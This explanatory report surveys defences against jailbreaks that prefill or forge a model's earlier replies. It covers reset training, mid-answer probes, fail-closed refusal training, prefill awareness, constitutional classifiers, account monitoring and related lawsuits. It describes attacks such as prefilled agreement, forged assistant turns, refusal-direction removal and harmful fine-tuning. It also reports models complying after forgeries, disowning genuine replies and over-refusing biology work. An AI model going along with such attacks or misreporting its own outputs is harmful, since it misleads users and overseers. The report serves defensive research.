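When a model recovers partway through a harmful answer, the answer still contains its harmful opening. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to discard that opening. When its answer turns unsafe, the model produces a reset token and writes a new answer. The software deletes everything up to and including the reset token before the user sees the answer. The deleted text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

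The training had two stages. First, the researchers cut unsafe answers at random points until a safety classifier judged the remaining piece unsafe, then trained the model to follow that piece with the reset token and a safe answer. As in recovery training, the loss excluded the unsafe text. This stage had little effect by itself. After it, a model based on Llama 3 8B reset only 0.2% of its answers to the safety tests.

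In the second stage, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In some pairs, the better answer started unsafely, reset and then became safe, while the worse one was unsafe throughout. Other pairs were meant to discourage unnecessary resets. In these, the better answer was safe, while the worse one started safely, reset and then became unsafe. After this stage, the Llama model reset 49.9% of its answers to the safety tests.

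On 1,033 harmful requests, the Llama model gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. The rate for Gemma 2 2B fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama's score for multi-turn conversation rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. The models almost never reset on tasks unrelated to safety. On the harmful requests, they sometimes reset answers that were already safe, and users waited about a second longer on average for the visible answer to begin.

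A reset can discard a prefill as easily as an opening the model wrote itself. But it discards only text in the current answer, so a forged reply in an earlier turn remains. It also relies on the surrounding software, and someone running an open-weight model can display the discarded text or prevent the model from choosing the reset token. When Zhang and colleagues made that token much less likely, the model gave unsafe answers about twice as often.

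Newer versions delete less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model go back to any point in its answer, since throwing away pages of text because of one toxic phrase is wasteful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model specifies the type of violation and how many tokens to undo. That paper also found that an AI judge rated answers from a model trained with the earlier paper's data strategy significantly worse than those from a standard model. Partial deletion suits a long, mostly harmless answer with one bad sentence, but it helps less against a prefill because the attacker has usually made the whole opening harmful.

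### Asking again partway through

*Any-Depth Alignment* builds two defences from the signal of harm it found at an inserted assistant marker, and neither defence changes the model's weights.

The "rethinking" version pauses the answer at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy. In the copy, it inserts the marker for a new assistant turn and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, it stops the real answer. If not, it discards the copy and continues. The "probe" version also inserts the marker, but it runs a simple classifier on the model's activations there instead of having the model write more tokens.

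The table compares these methods with recovery training on Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Refusals of harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Rethinking | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last column makes the two marker methods look better than they are, because their rates seem to count only the answers that the added check stopped and not the model's own refusals. Even so, the probe causes few extra refusals.

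Rethinking also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95% with 500-token prefills. Rethinking doesn't need access to the model's activations, so it can work with a closed model. The probe does need that access, but each check takes only about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is.

The inserted marker may help less against forged replies in earlier turns. In that attack, the model already begins its new answer after a fresh assistant marker and often complies anyway. Repeated checks could still catch the harmful answer as the model writes it. The paper did not test forged replies, but it tested four attacks that change only the user's message. On Gemma 2 9B, these succeeded more than half the time without the probe and 2% of the time with it.

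Someone who downloads the model can leave either defence out, and both let a few harmful tokens through before each check.

### Backup routes to a refusal

Coalson and Hong instead change how the model produces a refusal internally. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in many models, a pattern in the activations that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Removing this one pattern is often enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. Coalson and Hong found that six different jailbreaks weakened it. They call a model "fail-open" if it becomes unsafe when one part of its refusal mechanism fails.

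The training method is meant to give the model backup ways to refuse. It finds a refusal direction, removes it from the activations and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the new direction the model has learned to use, removes both and trains the model again, for a total of ten rounds. On harmless requests, it removes nothing and trains the model to keep its predictions close to the original ones.

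This seems to have worked as intended in Llama 3 8B, where removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When each round of training instead removed only the newest direction, removing all ten from the finished model made it comply with 97% of harmful requests, because the backups had depended on one another.

Across the five models, the six jailbreaks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time after fail-closed training, compared with 11.1% after recovery training. The fail-closed models also answered more of the harmless requests that sound harmful, 80% on average compared with 59%. This second comparison somewhat favours fail-closed training, because its training data included 200 other requests from the same benchmark.

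The results for prefills were less consistent. Coalson and Hong prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreement to help. Averaged over all models and lengths, the success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Most of the remaining average came from Llama 3 8B, where the rate was still 83.5–87.5%. The other four models averaged about 6%, with at most 5.5% for Qwen2.5 14B and both sizes of Gemma 2.

Llama 3 8B was the most robust of the five models against the other jailbreaks, which succeeded on it only 0.5% of the time. A model can therefore have several independent routes to a refusal and still use none of them once its answer begins by agreeing. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need explicit training on prefills. This seems right, but they did not test whether recovery training would have fixed Llama 3.

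### From prefills to forged turns

Recovery training, resets and the prefill tests described above all deal with the current answer. A forged reply in an earlier turn needs a slightly different training example. The history would contain a harmful request, a forged reply agreeing to help and a user message accepting the offer, and the loss would cover only the model's new reply. Since none of that reply is prefilled, the model would be trained to refuse despite the forged agreement, instead of to stop halfway through a sentence.

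The tampered transcripts used for training should also vary in length, because training against many-shot jailbreaking failed once the prompt was long enough. A model trained only on histories with one forged agreement may still fail on a history with 200.

### Can a model tell that a reply isn't its own?

If the model detected a forged reply, it would have a reason to disregard it. It has no record of its actual replies to check, but it can detect that a reply is unlike what it would have generated. It recalculates its predictions at every point in the history it processes, and a forged reply may differ sharply from them.

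A 2025 introspection experiment on several Claude models suggests that a model checks a reply partly against its own earlier predictions. Researchers showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced its answer with a random word. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, the models typically called it an accident. The researchers then repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for the inserted word at a point before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up an explanation for it. Adding the pattern after the answer had no similar effect.

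A random word is easy to spot, and plausible replies are harder. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested these with low-stakes preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. Harmful text would have confused the results, because a model might reject it for being harmful without noticing that someone else wrote it. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions that it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and measured two things:

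- **Detection**: whether the model, when asked afterwards, says that someone else wrote part of its earlier text.
- **Resistance**: whether its final answer moves away from the inserted position.

When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions and raised no false alarms on untouched text. It was worst at detecting complete replies inserted in an earlier turn, which API users can still forge on newer Claude models. Four of the eight models tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected almost none of the insertions.

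Detecting an insertion often did not stop the model from going along with it. When the researchers prefilled the start of the visible answer, Opus 4.5 detected the insertion but still went along with it in 28% of trials. When they forged earlier replies, it did this in only 4% of trials, but in another 28% it changed its answer without detecting the forgery.

Having another model rephrase the inserted text raised the odds of detection by a factor of 5 to 23 for the three Claude models, but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. Resistance is more useful than detection against jailbreaks, because a model can return to its normal answer without detecting that the text was inserted. However, these experiments tested preferences about games and snacks, and a preference for indie games may be easier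 to recover than a refusal.

The detection rate also depends heavily on how the model is asked. Letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its detection rate for inserted reasoning to about 95%, but much of this may come from an artefact of the test. When Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected inserted reasoning, it cited unusual structure 97% of the time, mostly the visible marker around the reasoning, which it rarely uses for casual questions. For forged earlier replies, it mostly cited an unfamiliar voice or a contradiction with its final answer. An attacker can imitate the model's voice, and detection fell when the inserted text did so.

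*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives the model even more help in its prefill test. The instructions put the chance of a prefill at 50% and list signs to look for. Ordinary conversations don't include such hints. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and simply asked 14 models to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted.

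A system-message warning about tampering raised Opus 4.5's detection rate by 24–28 percentage points and its resistance by 17–45 points. But when its earlier reply was genuine, the model moved away from that reply 12% of the time, up from 1%. A deployer could add such a warning without retraining the model, but the chatbot would then move away from its earlier replies to some honest users for no reason.

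### What OpenAI's rules say

Published rules can give a model a standard to follow when its own earlier words conflict with its training. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction from OpenAI, developers, users or other sources a level of authority, which the model uses to resolve conflicts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises the order of authority as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default.

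In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also says the model should obey users and developers except when their instructions "fall into specific categories that require refusal or safe completion". If a developer's direct instruction can't authorise a dangerous answer, an earlier "yes" from the assistant shouldn't be able to either, whether it is forged or real.

The rule describes what OpenAI wants, and its models don't always comply, as GPT-5's poor results against forged dialogues showed.

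### Learning the forgeries instead of the lesson

A model trained on tampered transcripts might learn to recognise only the particular forgeries in its training data. Recovery training shows some signs of this. Its effect fades with prefills much longer than those in training, and it can fail on different attacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that one automated jailbreak that rewrites the user's message succeeded 94% of the time on Gemma 2 9B with recovery training and 92% without it.

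But recovery training can also help against attacks unlike anything in the training data. Coalson and Hong tried random respellings of harmful requests, with up to 7,200 attempts per request. The training cut this attack's success rate from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B, but only from 98% to 58% on Llama 2 7B.

Developers can check for memorisation by leaving whole types of tampering out of the training data and testing on those. For example, they could train on prefills and single forged replies, then test on deleted refusals, long invented dialogues and replies from another model. Testing on new examples of the same types would be much less informative.

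Prefill awareness, a model's ability to detect that it didn't write the earlier replies attributed to it, makes these tests harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran one set of tests on transcripts in which an assistant had already begun to misbehave. When asked about the earlier turns, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of the transcripts. If a model behaves well because it detects a clumsy forgery, its score will overstate how well it would respond to a careful one. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring awareness alongside behaviour. Testers could also have the target model write the forged replies under different instructions, so that they sound more like its own.

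### Refusing honest edits

A model that learned to treat every unfamiliar reply as an attack would irritate the many developers and writers who edit histories for ordinary reasons.

If the training data contained forged replies only before refusals, the model could learn to refuse whenever it sees one. Pairing each forged history with a harmless one edited in the same way can help prevent this. In one example, a forged reply in which the model agrees to help precedes a request for malware, and the model should refuse. In the other, a reply written by the user precedes a request for a birthday poem, and the model should continue in the same style.

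The over-refusal tests described above mostly use harmless requests with ordinary histories, so they don't cover this problem. A better test would compare how often a model answers the same harmless request after a genuine history, a summarised history and a history containing hand-written examples.

### Disowning genuine replies

A suspicious model may also reject things it really said. Wang and colleagues showed models long records of programming work and asked whether the work was their own, which it sometimes was. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always said no, even for most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded than work that had failed, so their answers depended on the quality of the work as well as on who did it.

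When forgeries are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly disowned 4.0% of its genuine earlier replies in the preference test. If 1% of earlier replies were forged and a model with this false-alarm rate caught them all, then out of 10,000 replies it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 396. About 80% of its flags would be false alarms.

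Disowning a reply can also do harm. A user who received bad medical advice from a chatbot should be able to ask about it without being told that the chatbot never gave it. It would be safer for the model to say that the earlier reply was wrong, which it can judge from the text, and leave a provenance check to determine who wrote it.

### Fine-tuning open weights

Anyone with a model's weights can undo any of this training by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six small updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The version with recovery training did somewhat better in several similar tests but remained vulnerable.

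Harmless fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a Gemma 2 9B model with recovery training refused 90% of the time on 100-token prefills, but only 10% of the time after 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions. A developer who adapts an open-weight model to answer customer questions could remove this protection without noticing. The probe still caught more than 99% of the 100-token prefills after 1,000 steps of the same kind of training, and about 90% after training on harmful examples.

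Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that limits how far the model's first few tokens can change. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for the standard method. A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers could require this method. People who fine-tune a downloaded model can choose any method, and someone trying to remove its refusals would have no reason to choose this one.

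## Filters and account monitoring outside the model

When training fails and a model starts to write something harmful, a separate program can still stop the text before it reaches the user. This program, called a classifier or filter, is often a smaller language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. A filter that checks the answer works the same way regardless of who wrote the history, because instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whether the user got them by forging an earlier reply or by regenerating the answer 500 times.

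If a filter misses a share m of harmful answers, the chance that an attempt gets a harmful answer past it is p(H, x) × m. For example, if a prefill raises p(H, x) to 80% and the filter misses 5% of harmful answers, 4% of attempts succeed. Repeated attempts help less than independent ones would, because a filter that blocks one answer will probably block a similar one. But they still help, which is why providers monitor accounts as well as answers.

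### What each filter can notice

Filters differ in how much of the conversation they receive, and this determines which kinds of tampering they can notice.

| Tampering | Filter on the newest message | Filter on the answer | Filter on the whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reply, then a bland request | Nothing | A harmful answer | The forged text and a harmful answer |
| Invented dialogue inside the user's message | The dialogue | A harmful answer | The dialogue and a harmful answer |
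| Prefill | The request, if it looks harmful | A harmful answer | The prefill and a harmful answer |
| Deleted refusal | The request, if it looks harmful | A harmful answer | A harmful answer, but not the deletion |
| Regeneration | The same request each time | A harmful answer, once one appears | A harmful answer, but not the discarded ones |

A filter that checks only the answer can respond to every row, but some answers are hard to judge without the question. "Double the second ingredient and leave it overnight" could come from a bread recipe or a bomb manual. A filter that checks the whole exchange can distinguish the two, but it also processes any history the user has forged, which might make a dangerous answer look innocent.

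There is good evidence that monitors should judge what the assistant does instead of what it reads. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In some, the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others, an outsider had planted a malicious instruction in material the agent read. The researchers measured how often a monitor ranked a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Monitors that judged the assistant's actions scored 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the planted instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on the planted instructions.

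That failure probably happened because the harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent refused to follow. A forged history creates the same difficulty, since a model may still refuse the request that follows it. This is an argument by analogy, because the benchmark doesn't include forged histories.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first warning came after the agent's first harmful step but before it finished the task. Every monitor did poorly on this measure for the split tasks. A late warning may justify banning an account, but by then the agent may have already emailed stolen data.

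### Five defences on the prompt side

Meng and colleagues tested their dialogue injection attack against five defences that all worked on the prompt. A moderation service and a second language model screened the prompt for harmful content, and a statistical filter checked it for unnatural text. The other two added safety reminders, one in the system message and one after the user's text.

The researchers took attack prompts that had already worked on Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, and measured the share that still got through the filters. The share averaged 0.93 for the attack's first method and 0.82 for its second. Averages for four other jailbreaks work out at 0.52 to 0.71. The statistical filter raises all these averages because it stopped no prompts from any of the attacks. Without it, the two methods average 0.91 and 0.77. The second language model was the most effective filter, but it stopped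 only about a third of the prompts from either method.

Meng and colleagues deliberately left out filters on the chatbot's answer, so these results provide little evidence about them. They argued that such filters have to wait for the complete answer, while chat services send answers a few words at a time. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a filter that doesn't need to wait for the complete answer.

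### Constitutional classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters using a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training turned the rules into example questions and answers. The team then translated and reworded these examples and added known jailbreak techniques to make the training material more varied.

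Sharma and colleagues trained two filters. One checks the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the software stops the answer immediately. They report that this output filter reduces the threat from many-shot jailbreaking and other attacks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

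The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version, tested automatically, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on the version with these modest increases. Anthropic says participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak.

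Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters with one that evaluates the answer alongside the conversation that led to it. This took more compute, so they added a lighter first check. In the final system, a simple probe on Claude's internal activations monitors every exchange as Claude writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

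The table compares four versions. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Filter system | Computing cost of the filters | Serious weaknesses | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and answer filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
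| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to computing, a large reduction. The evidence that it is also more robust is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

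Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some for the version with two external filters, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that had defeated the oldest system cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this, because the size of the drop varied and attackers may find methods that reduce answer quality less.

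The headline results of both studies combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how well the filters handle forged histories in particular.

### Who gets refused by mistake

A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests, but they aren't spread evenly across users. A toxicologist may trigger the filter every day, while someone who asks for recipes may never do so.

Filters can burden some users much more than others, as Claude Fable 5's did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals counted refusals as failures, Fable's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93% to 56%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology at launch so that it could release the model for other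 uses while it refined the filter. An August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic still considered Fable unusable for professional biology research.

Companies can also keep filters too secret. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards against certain AI development work, so users couldn't tell when these had affected an answer. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, but warned in a statement to Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives. When blocks are visible, someone who keeps regenerating can see which attempts failed, but an honest user can also see that the answer came from a different model.

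### Counting across branches

Suppose a user regenerates the answer to a borderline request 200 times and gets 199 refusals. Each attempt has the same history and message, and a refusal contains nothing for an output filter to flag. Only a record of all the attempts shows that one person made the same request 200 times.

Operators can use such a record to count regenerations, branches that begin just before a refusal, and the share of requests that trigger a filter. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for near-copies of requests the system has already refused, and for sudden shifts from ordinary questions to sensitive ones. These signals don't depend on detecting a forged message, so they also work when every reply in the history is genuine.

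Microsoft scores customers of its Azure OpenAI service on how often its filters detect harmful content and how severe that content is. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score because they suggest the misuse is intentional. An automated system usually reviews flagged material first, and employees may look at cases it can't settle. Microsoft then emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

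OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message to ChatGPT may seem harmless until a pattern emerges "within a long conversation—or across conversations". Trained staff review flagged accounts in context. OpenAI may ban the user, close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

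Monitoring is harder when users reach the model through another company's product, because all of that company's users may look like one customer. OpenAI therefore asks deployers to send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each user that doesn't reveal their name or email address. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole organisation. But the identifier is optional, and a blocked user can come back under a new one unless the deployer prevents it. If an organisation that doesn't send identifiers repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

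Deployers can do some of this monitoring themselves. Microsoft offers a dashboard that shows each user's abuse score from 0 to 1, how that score has changed, and the number and share of the user's requests that were abusive. Microsoft advises deployers to check these figures against other information before suspending anyone.

### The cost to honest users

That advice matters because false alarms cluster in the same accounts. If a service reviews anyone with three flags in a month, and its filter wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary messages, then about 150 of a million people who each send 200 ordinary messages that month would reach three flags by chance. A crime novelist or toxicologist who sends as many messages, but triggers the filter with 5% of them, would reach three flags in more than 99% of months.

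Counting regenerations has the same weakness, since a novelist may regenerate one violent scene dozens of times. Security testers look even more suspicious because they send forged histories on purpose. OpenAI's usage policies cover attempts to get around its safeguards, so good intentions alone may not protect an independent researcher's account.

Published figures don't show how often companies ban the wrong people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. But most banned users may never have appealed, and the ban total includes people who broke other rules, such as Anthropic's limits on which countries it serves.

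Account monitoring also requires companies to keep and sometimes read private conversations. Anthropic made 30-day storage of prompts and answers a condition of using Fable 5. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because the storage would have exposed its secret questions. Microsoft lets some customers with confidential data opt out of human review, but says detection may then be less accurate. OpenAI recommends hashed identifiers, which hide a user's name but not what the user wrote.

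### Harms and models that filters don't cover

Filters protect only against the harms a company has chosen to look for. The human tests of constitutional classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The special filters on Fable 5 and 5.1 also cover hacking, attempts to copy the model and some AI development tasks. Microsoft's dashboard tracks hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. A script for a phone scam could fall outside all these categories, leaving refusal training as the main protection.

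OpenAI's bans on individual safety identifiers are narrower still and currently apply to suspicious biology or chemistry activity. Deployers whose products carry other risks need their own filters and rules for suspending users.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier or the probe, just as they can skip checks on prefills, and there is no account for a provider to suspend.

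## Who is responsible for an output steered by an edited history

When a harmful answer gets past both the model's training and the filters around it, the company may blame the user. Companies have made different versions of this argument in three prominent disputes. Character.AI said a teenager had written some of the chatbot's offending replies himself. OpenAI said The New York Times had given ChatGPT parts of the newspaper's articles. In another case, OpenAI said a 16-year-old had disguised why he was asking.

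### Edited replies on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a months-long romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI bot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, said the company had found several cases in which Setzer changed a bot's reply to make it explicit, and that Setzer had written the most sexually graphic responses.

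If this is accurate, Setzer used the app's own edit button to forge assistant messages. But the statement concerns only sexually explicit replies and doesn't mention the last exchange Garcia described, in which the bot urged him to come home to it. It also doesn't address what the bot wrote after the edits. A model tends to continue a pattern, so an edited reply could have made the next, unedited one more explicit too.

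Character.AI's logs could settle much of this if they contain each original reply, the edited version, the time of the edit and the bot's next message. The app also labels edited replies, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), an NPR report on a second case. Two Texas families brought that case in December 2024, and their lawyers said the chats they cited were unedited.

Character.AI later stopped minors from editing bots' replies. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* describes editing as a way for users to add content that the company might otherwise block. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company would bar under-18s from chatting with its bots starting in late November.

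In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't decide who wrote what. The parties then agreed to settle before any trial could test Ruoti's statement. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits.

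### The New York Times and the "hacked" chatbot

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its complaint included near-verbatim excerpts of its articles that chatbots had produced. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms of use (Reuters, *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit*, 2024). OpenAI said in its filing that this had taken "tens of thousands of attempts". It also said the Times had to feed in portions of the articles it wanted back, Silicon Republic reported.

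The Times answered that prompting ChatGPT with the first few words or sentences of an article was enough to reveal copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The newspaper objected that OpenAI was treating the detection of copying as the wrongdoing.

Both sides could be right, because they are making different claims. OpenAI is mainly talking about how often the model reproduces articles in ordinary use. In a brief filed in October 2026, it said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports. That is 1.2 per million. At that rate, 30,000 ordinary chats would produce an average of 0.04 verbatim outputs, so persistence alone is unlikely to explain the Times's examples. The prompts must have mattered a lot. (The comparison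 is rough, since the models had changed in the meantime.)

The Times's claim is about what the model contains. The opening sentences of an article don't supply the rest of it, so a model that continues the article word for word must have learned those words somewhere. Even at a rate of 1.2 per million chats, a billion chats would produce 1,200 verbatim outputs.

The 24 outputs come from one side's expert, and the two sides also disagree about the records. In July 2026, the Times and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If OpenAI did delete logs, a search would miss any outputs in them.

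Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, at the start of November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which resolves claims without a trial. The main issue is whether training on the articles was fair use, a copyright exception. The court could decide that without ruling on who was responsible for the outputs in the complaint.

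### OpenAI's defence in Raine

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. In its answer that November, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

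*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* lists the terms of use that OpenAI said the teenager appeared to have broken. They require parental consent for users under 18, forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and forbid bypassing its protective measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI said the model had pointed him to support more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions.

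His parents agree that he got past the warnings, but say he only had to give harmless-sounding reasons. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming him for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Raine edited the model's replies, and ChatGPT gave users no ordinary way to do so. Both sides describe a dispute about how he framed his own messages, so a signed history would have passed every check.

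OpenAI says a full reading of the chats supports its case, but the 100 referrals could support either side. They show that a safeguard worked many times, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and then continued the conversation. It would be useful to check what the model wrote after each referral, and whether the user's explanations were believable given everything he had said before.

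Other plaintiffs have since complained that safeguards are easy to bypass. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints describe some guardrails as easy to circumvent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. California courts have combined many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI treats circumvention as a user's breach of its rules, but the states cite it as evidence that the product was less safe than advertised.

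### Rules in the United States

Terms of use are a contract between the company and the user. They let the company suspend an account and may help it defend against a claim by an adult who agreed to them. They protect the company much less against claims by anyone else. A stranger hurt with the help of a chatbot's instructions never agreed to the terms, and minors can usually cancel their contracts, as the families in Texas did in their lawsuit, *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). A rule against bypassing safeguards can also work against the company, because it shows that the company expected people to try.

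That matters because foreseeability is central to American product liability. In many states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Forbidding a misuse in the instructions does not by itself give the company a complete defence. Under California's standard jury instruction, the company has that defence only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and so should count as the only cause of the harm. The word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's list is important for this reason.

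A company would struggle to argue that history editing in general is unforeseeable. Microsoft has published an attack that forges conversation history, Anthropic tests its models on forged replies, and Character.AI built an edit button. A company could still argue that a particular use was unforeseeable, or that it had taken reasonable precautions.

Foreseeable misuse can also reduce what a user recovers. Suppose a jury puts an injured user's losses at $1 million and finds the user 60% at fault. In California, the user could still recover $400,000. In Florida, the user would generally recover nothing, because the user was mostly to blame for the injury.

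Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

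An edit button seems to be on the app side of that line and the edited sentence on the expression side, but the button does harm only through the sentences that people write with it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical analysis of the ruling, Goldman similarly calls the distinction "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman also argues that designing an app is itself expression, which the US Constitution protects. A court could still ask whether minors needed the edit button.

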